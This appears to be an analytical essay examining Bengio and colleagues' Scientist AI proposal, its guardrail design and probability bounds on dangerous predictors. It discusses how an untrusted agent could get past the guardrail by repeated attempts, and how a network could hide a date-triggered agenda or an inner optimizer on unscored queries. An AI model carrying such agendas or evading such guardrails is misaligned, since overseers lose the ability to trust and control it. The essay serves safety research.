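Even if every query has positive probability, the trainer needs something to score the answers against. The dataset contains no outcomes for many of the queries Scientist AI is meant to answer, such as whether an author's claim is true or what harm would follow from releasing a forecast. The 2025 paper proposes generating training examples from a learned world model, a network that samples theories in proportion to their posterior probability.

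The training target can also differ from the posterior if the world model lacks a relevant theory. Suppose two theories are equally probable given the data. Under one, releasing a certain forecast would cause harm with probability 0.2, and under the other it would cause none, so P_n gives 0.1. If the world model lacks the first theory, it generates only harmless outcomes, and an answer of 0 minimizes the log loss on those outcomes. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where success is guaranteed only by visiting every spot. It suggests at least giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed.

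### Convergence on the queries people ask

Bengio and colleagues extend their argument from the minimizer to a real network by assuming that errors above a shrinking margin become vanishingly rare among deployment queries (Assumption 4.13). Uniqueness under π doesn't guarantee this.

They prove from the assumption that confident errors become rare. At a tolerance of 0.1, a confident error is an answer above 0.95 where the target is below 0.9, or below 0.05 where the target is above 0.1. Every such answer is off by more than 0.05, so the assumption already covers all of them once the margin has shrunk below 0.05. The proof is sound, but it adds little to the assumption.

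Bengio and colleagues concede in Remark 4.15 of the same paper that any network with finite training may still be overconfident on some queries that are rare in deployment. How often those queries come up depends on who chooses them. For example, the paper describes using the predictor as a guardrail that judges actions proposed by an untrusted AI agent. If the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000 and the agent tries 10,000 of them, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through, assuming the errors are independent. The agent's search finds the mistakes even though the predictor has no goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from the scope of their argument.

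Their design can also use extra computation on a hard query. A second model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, and the predictor estimates how probable these are and averages over them. When an unscored query breaks down into familiar ones, this replaces an undetermined answer with a determined one. But each step is itself a query, usually with a longer context than the original, so training may have covered it even less.

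### Extra weight for questions about harm

The errors that matter most for safety are those about harm. Requirement 5.17 makes J an average over π and gives safety-relevant queries a total share of at least τ. Together these queries can't contribute more than the whole excess loss ε, so

average KL on safety queries ≤ ε/τ

For τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, the average is at most 0.01 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the average error is at most 0.07.

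This doesn't bound the KL divergence for each answer. A query that makes up a thousandth of the safety share could have a divergence of 10 nats. The requirement also sets no minimum weight for individual safety queries, so by itself it would allow some to have zero weight.

The average is also less reassuring than it looks because the guardrail works with log-odds. It estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns this a 55 per cent probability, the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm from releasing that answer, and the system returns no prediction.

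Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the correct probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.001. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with α = 1 should withhold the answer. If the network gives 0.0001 both with and without the release, the guardrail releases the answer. The network's KL divergence on the release query is only 0.0014 nats, so it could make this mistake on every safety query and stay well within the average of 0.01. The squared difference in log-odds would be 5.3 for the same mistake, but computing that requires the target probability, not just a yes/no outcome.

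A network could easily make this mistake without any plan behind it. If it hasn't learned what difference releasing an answer makes, it will tend to give the same probability of harm either way, so the guardrail will detect no added risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that starting the network with log-odds near zero biases it against assigning harm a low probability. That would help a guardrail that compares the probability of harm with a fixed limit, but theirs compares the probabilities with and without release. If both are still 0.5, the difference is zero and the guardrail lets the answer through.

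Testers could probably catch the blatant cases. If the chance of harm is 0.3 with release and 0.01 without it, a network that answers 0.01 both times has a KL divergence of 0.78 nats on the first query. A modest number of such cases in training would make the mistake visible in the loss. Small increases in risk are harder to detect, and they can add up over a long deployment. The paper acknowledges that individually acceptable releases could together exceed the limit for the whole system. Even for a perfect predictor, it treats as a separate assumption that the guardrail is adequate over a whole deployment.

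### Rare in every loss band

Bengio and colleagues have a second line of defense that doesn't require the network to reach P_n. They fix a harmful event H and call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities in this definition come from P_n. They then divide predictors into narrow bands by training loss.

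Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialized. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 says that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C · R

Within any band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C times the initial share. The initial share is at most R, so the share after training is at most C · R. The overall probability is an average of these shares over the bands, so it is also at most C · R. For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training raises the share by at most a factor of 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

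The theorem is useful only if C · R is small, and the paper says neither number can be computed directly in practice. Nobody can estimate R for the low-loss bands by sampling randomly initialized networks, because they almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's. The paper proposes searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

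The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. One of the paper's examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. Suppose this harm requires the guardrail to approve 100 bad replies for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

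An appendix makes the same case geometrically. Suppose a predictor's errors can point in d directions, of which m matter for the harm, and all directions are equally likely. On average, a fraction m/d of the total squared error then lies in the harmful directions. The share of predictors for which this fraction is v or more, with v above m/d, is at most

exp[−(d/2) · KL(v ‖ m/d)]

where KL is the divergence between two yes/no forecasts. With 1,000 directions, 10 of them harmful, the average fraction is 0.01. If a predictor is dangerous only when the fraction reaches 0.1, the bound is about 4 × 10^(−32).

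### Flat directions and shared mistakes

This estimate treats all directions alike, but the loss is more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. Near the minimum, J is roughly a weighted sum of squared errors, with weights proportional to π, so a predictor can be far off on a query with a small weight and still be in a low-loss band. The estimate weakens if the harmful errors line up with such flat directions (Remark B.4 in the paper).

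If the 10 harmful directions have less weight than the other 990, and predictors are spread evenly over everything a thin band allows, then harmful errors make up a much larger share of the total error.

| Weight of harmful directions relative to the others | Typical fraction of squared error in harmful directions |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.01 |
| 1/100 | 0.50 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.99 |

In the last row, a threshold of 0.1 no longer separates dangerous predictors from typical ones. If the harm requires all ten answers to be too low, and each answer is equally likely to be too high or too low, about one predictor in 1,000 has the harmful pattern.

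At zero weight, the band places no limit on the error. Lowering the loss shrinks the errors on scored queries but doesn't affect the others, so as training approaches the minimum, nearly all the remaining error is in the unscored answers. Requirement 3.34 excludes queries with zero weight, but at a weight of 10^(−96), such as a random string of tokens would get, the loss still barely changes with the error.

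This problem arises only if the harmful queries are neglected more than the harmless ones. In natural language, nearly every query has a tiny weight. Ten harmful queries among a billion equally neglected ones still account for a tiny part of the error, and the extra weight required for safety queries is meant to reduce that part further. A harm that requires thousands of independent mistakes also remains very improbable in flat directions. If 10,000 answers each independently have an even chance of being too low, the probability that all of them are too low is about 10^(−3,010).

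Independence is therefore the more important assumption. A network computes all its answers from the same weights, so one fault can affect thousands of them. Suppose a single term in the network lowers every estimate of harm, and in 1 per cent of networks it lowers them enough to cause all 10,000 mistakes in the chatbot example. Those mistakes then occur together with probability 0.01. The network that ignores the difference between releasing and withholding an answer has a fault of this kind. So does a network whose world model missed a theory, because the omission affects every question the theory bears on.

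Experiments have found such shared faults. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs misjudged the passive sentences, which would be practically impossible if each run's errors were independent coin flips.

The appendix has terms for these effects. One measures how far the initialization departs from an even spread of predictors, and another measures how well features visible to the optimizer, such as gradients, can single out the dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small compared with the sparsity term, which grows with the number of directions. To test the second, they propose checking whether gradients or other training features predict membership in a stand-in for the dangerous set. The test would be worth running, because their expectation so far rests on an argument, not on measurements.

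### Does anything push free answers toward harm?

Proponents can reply that a pattern of mistakes still needs a cause. Bengio and colleagues compare a hard-to-reach harm to a needle in a haystack, which a process can find reliably only with a signal that it is getting closer. They remove such a signal by banning training signals based on the consequences of deployment, even for choosing between saved versions of the network. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many queries.

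Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give a less technical version in *The Scientist AI*. A randomly initialized network has no coherent goals, and neither does the target, so the difficulty is to keep training from introducing goals in between. They don't claim that training can't introduce goals. They expect that if the estimator did end up with implicit preferences, having to give explicit causal reasons would make them harder to hide.

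The reply has some merit, because an undetermined answer is very different from a hidden goal. A simple example in the 2026 paper illustrates this. A number z goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the system's released forecast, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range becomes correct once released.

Suppose a predictor always answers 0.6, only because of its initial weights. Then z drifts upward by 0.2 per step on average, or about 20 in 100 steps. The arbitrary answer affects z, but the predictor isn't steering it toward anything, and if something knocks z down by 50, the forecast stays the same. A second predictor answers 0.75 when z is below 10, 0.25 when it is above 10 and 0.5 at 10. If something knocks z down by 50, these forecasts bring it back. A single arbitrary constant is enough to produce drift, but to behave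 as if it had the goal of keeping z near 10, a predictor needs the right answer at each value of z.

Scientist AI handles such self-fulfilling forecasts by asking how probable the event would be if the system released the forecast q. This question has one correct answer for each q. Ordinary code outside the network then chooses which forecast to release, using explicit criteria that people can audit. Another option is to ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites 2023 work by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues for this option.

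Both methods remove the predictor's choice among self-fulfilling forecasts, at least for a predictor that matches P_n. But they produce many questions about events that never happen, so training has few outcomes to score the answers against. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

The 2026 paper also formally defines having no preference among consequences. It considers shuffles of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping "up" and "down" in the example. P_n treats the shuffled futures alike. A predictor with this symmetry must push z up at −5 as strongly as it pushes z down at 5, which excludes both the constant 0.6 and steering toward 10. The paper states that the symmetry still allows steering toward 0, because the mirror image of 0 is 0.

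A half-trained network will usually lack this symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require only that the training process have it. They say this follows if π gives shuffled queries equal weight. That seems right for the objective but not for gradient descent on shared weights. Suppose a red and a blue ticket have equal chances in a future lottery, and no training query is about either. If the word "red" appears in other training queries and "blue" doesn't, training can change the answer about the red ticket while leaving the answer about the blue one unchanged. This asymmetry comes from vocabulary, not from anyone's preferences, and it can arise even though the objective is symmetric.

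A different possible cause is a learned optimizer. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues for the worry that a trained network could contain an inner process that searches for outputs by its own criterion. Training might produce such a process because searching helps with prediction, and its criterion might agree with the objective on every scored query but differ elsewhere. In that case no signal for harm would be necessary, because the network would acquire the criterion along with the ability to search.

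Their answer is that a dangerous inner optimizer must either show up in the system's explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which they describe as high-loss behavior. But the pattern adds almost nothing to the loss on queries with little or no weight. For those queries, the answer depends on the claim that such patterns are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favor them. A single inner optimizer could produce thousands of errors, so counting the errors as if they were independent would greatly understate its probability. None of this shows that training a Scientist AI would produce one.

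### What a hidden agenda would cost

The 2025 paper gives other reasons to expect hidden agendas to be rare. Its prior penalizes long theories, and describing an agent with goals takes extra bits. Adding an agenda may also make a theory's predictions worse. Finally, the network has limited capacity, so working out a long-term plan would leave less of it for accurate prediction.

The agenda no longer reduces accuracy in training if it affects only queries that training doesn't score. The network would still need to tell these queries from the scored ones, but it could do so with a short rule that activates the agenda only for questions about events after a certain date. Statements in the Scientist AI dataset carry dates, and a question about events after the last of them has no recorded outcome.

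Bengio and colleagues try to exclude such switches by requiring every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. This requirement constrains the theories behind P_n, but a network that only approximates P_n could still change its behavior at the date, unless training also scored its answers to questions about later events.

An agenda adds to a theory's description length, which lowers the agenda's probability in the target posterior. But gradient descent doesn't choose a network's weights by the length of a theory. Other pressures may push the network toward simplicity. Weight decay, for example, would shrink weights that serve only unscored queries.

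It wouldn't erode machinery that the network also uses for its ordinary work. A good predictor of human affairs has to model people who plan and deceive, and an agenda could reuse that machinery. Picking out one agent from a million that the network already models takes about 20 bits. Under a prior that halves with each bit, this multiplies the probability by about 10^(−6), a substantial reduction but nowhere near 10^(−20,000). Connecting that agent's aims to the network's answers would take more bits, and nobody knows how many.

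So the argument that a hidden agenda would take up limited capacity and reduce accuracy still makes such an agenda less likely, even on unscored queries, but the argument is weaker there. Researchers could test the claim about limited capacity by training networks of different sizes with a planted agenda and measuring how much accuracy each one loses.

In *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critic raises a problem that does not depend on training errors. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might correctly answer with steps that include building an AI agent, so a unique and accurate answer can still be dangerous to act on. The critic also doubts that a system can learn how the world works without acting in it. Neither objection concerns uniqueness, and the Scientist AI design relies on the guardrail to handle the first.

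The posterior could also be the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* credits Paul Christiano, in 2016, with the concern that it may include theories that explain the data and also encode hidden goals. Suppose an honest theory assigns probability 0.2 to harm from releasing a certain answer, and a malign theory assigns 0. If both fit the data equally well and the malign theory takes 20 more bits to describe, its weight is about one in a million, and P_n stays at about 0.2. If the malign theory instead gives the observed data about a million times as much probability, the two have about equal weight despite its extra length, and P_n drops to about 0.1.

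Bengio and colleagues reply that P_n can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. If that model came to dominate the posterior, they expect people would find it by asking the system to explain its data. They also expect it to make the guardrail more cautious, because a theory that describes a malicious agent would predict the harm the agent does. This last point holds for a theory that openly predicts the harm, but the theory in the example predicts none. If such a theory had substantial weight in the posterior, covering every query and training to the exact minimum would not help, because the network would then reproduce the theory's influence exactly.
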